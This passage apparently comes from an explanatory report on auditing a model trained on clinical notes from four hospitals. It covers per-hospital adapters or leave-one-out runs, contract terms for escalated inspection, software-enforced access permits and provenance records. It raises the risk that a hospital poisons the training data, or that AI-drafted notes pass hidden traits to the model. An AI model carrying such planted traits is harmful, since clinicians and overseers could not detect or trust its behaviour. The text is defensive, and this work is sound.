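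It also helps to keep each hospital's contribution separable. The consortium could train one expert or adapter per hospital, or at least budget for four extra training runs, each leaving out one hospital's data. A single model trained on all the data together may perform better, but it makes any later accusation against a hospital harder to prove or disprove.

The contract should include a right to escalated inspection, which means closer access to the data if agreed conditions are met. It needs to specify:

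- which audit results count as an alarm
- who may read the notes, and under what duty of confidentiality
- how many notes they may read, and who selects them
- how soon the hospital must provide access
- what happens if it refuses, such as removal of its contribution

Software could enforce part of this agreement. In an example from Kassem and colleagues, a hospital writes its conditions for access as a program. The program checks for signatures from designated people and proof of payment, then issues a permit that the system guarding the data will accept. The hospital can also demand proof that the data will go only to a TEE. The same design could release a few notes to an inspector who presents a signed alarm from the agreed auditor. However, it lets data owners change or withdraw their conditions, so the contract should forbid that while the model is in use.

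Finally, the consortium needs a record of who supplied what. For each delivery of notes, it should list the hospital, the date, the number of notes, a hash of the dataset, the source record system and the person who approved the export. It should also state whether an AI system drafted any of the notes, because those could pass on traits to the model that no reader would notice. A list of the training rounds each hospital joined would let an auditor trace a change in the model to its possible sources. Kassem and colleagues suggest keeping access logs on a distributed ledger, a shared record that no single party can rewrite. With four hospitals, it may be enough for each to keep a signed copy.

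Hospitals must also keep the original notes for as long as the model is in use, because a hash is useless to an inspector without them.

The developer should write down the acceptable level of risk before the audit begins. An alarm that means a 16 percent risk is probably false, and the developer will be tempted to dismiss it for that reason once the consortium has paid for training and doctors are waiting for the model.
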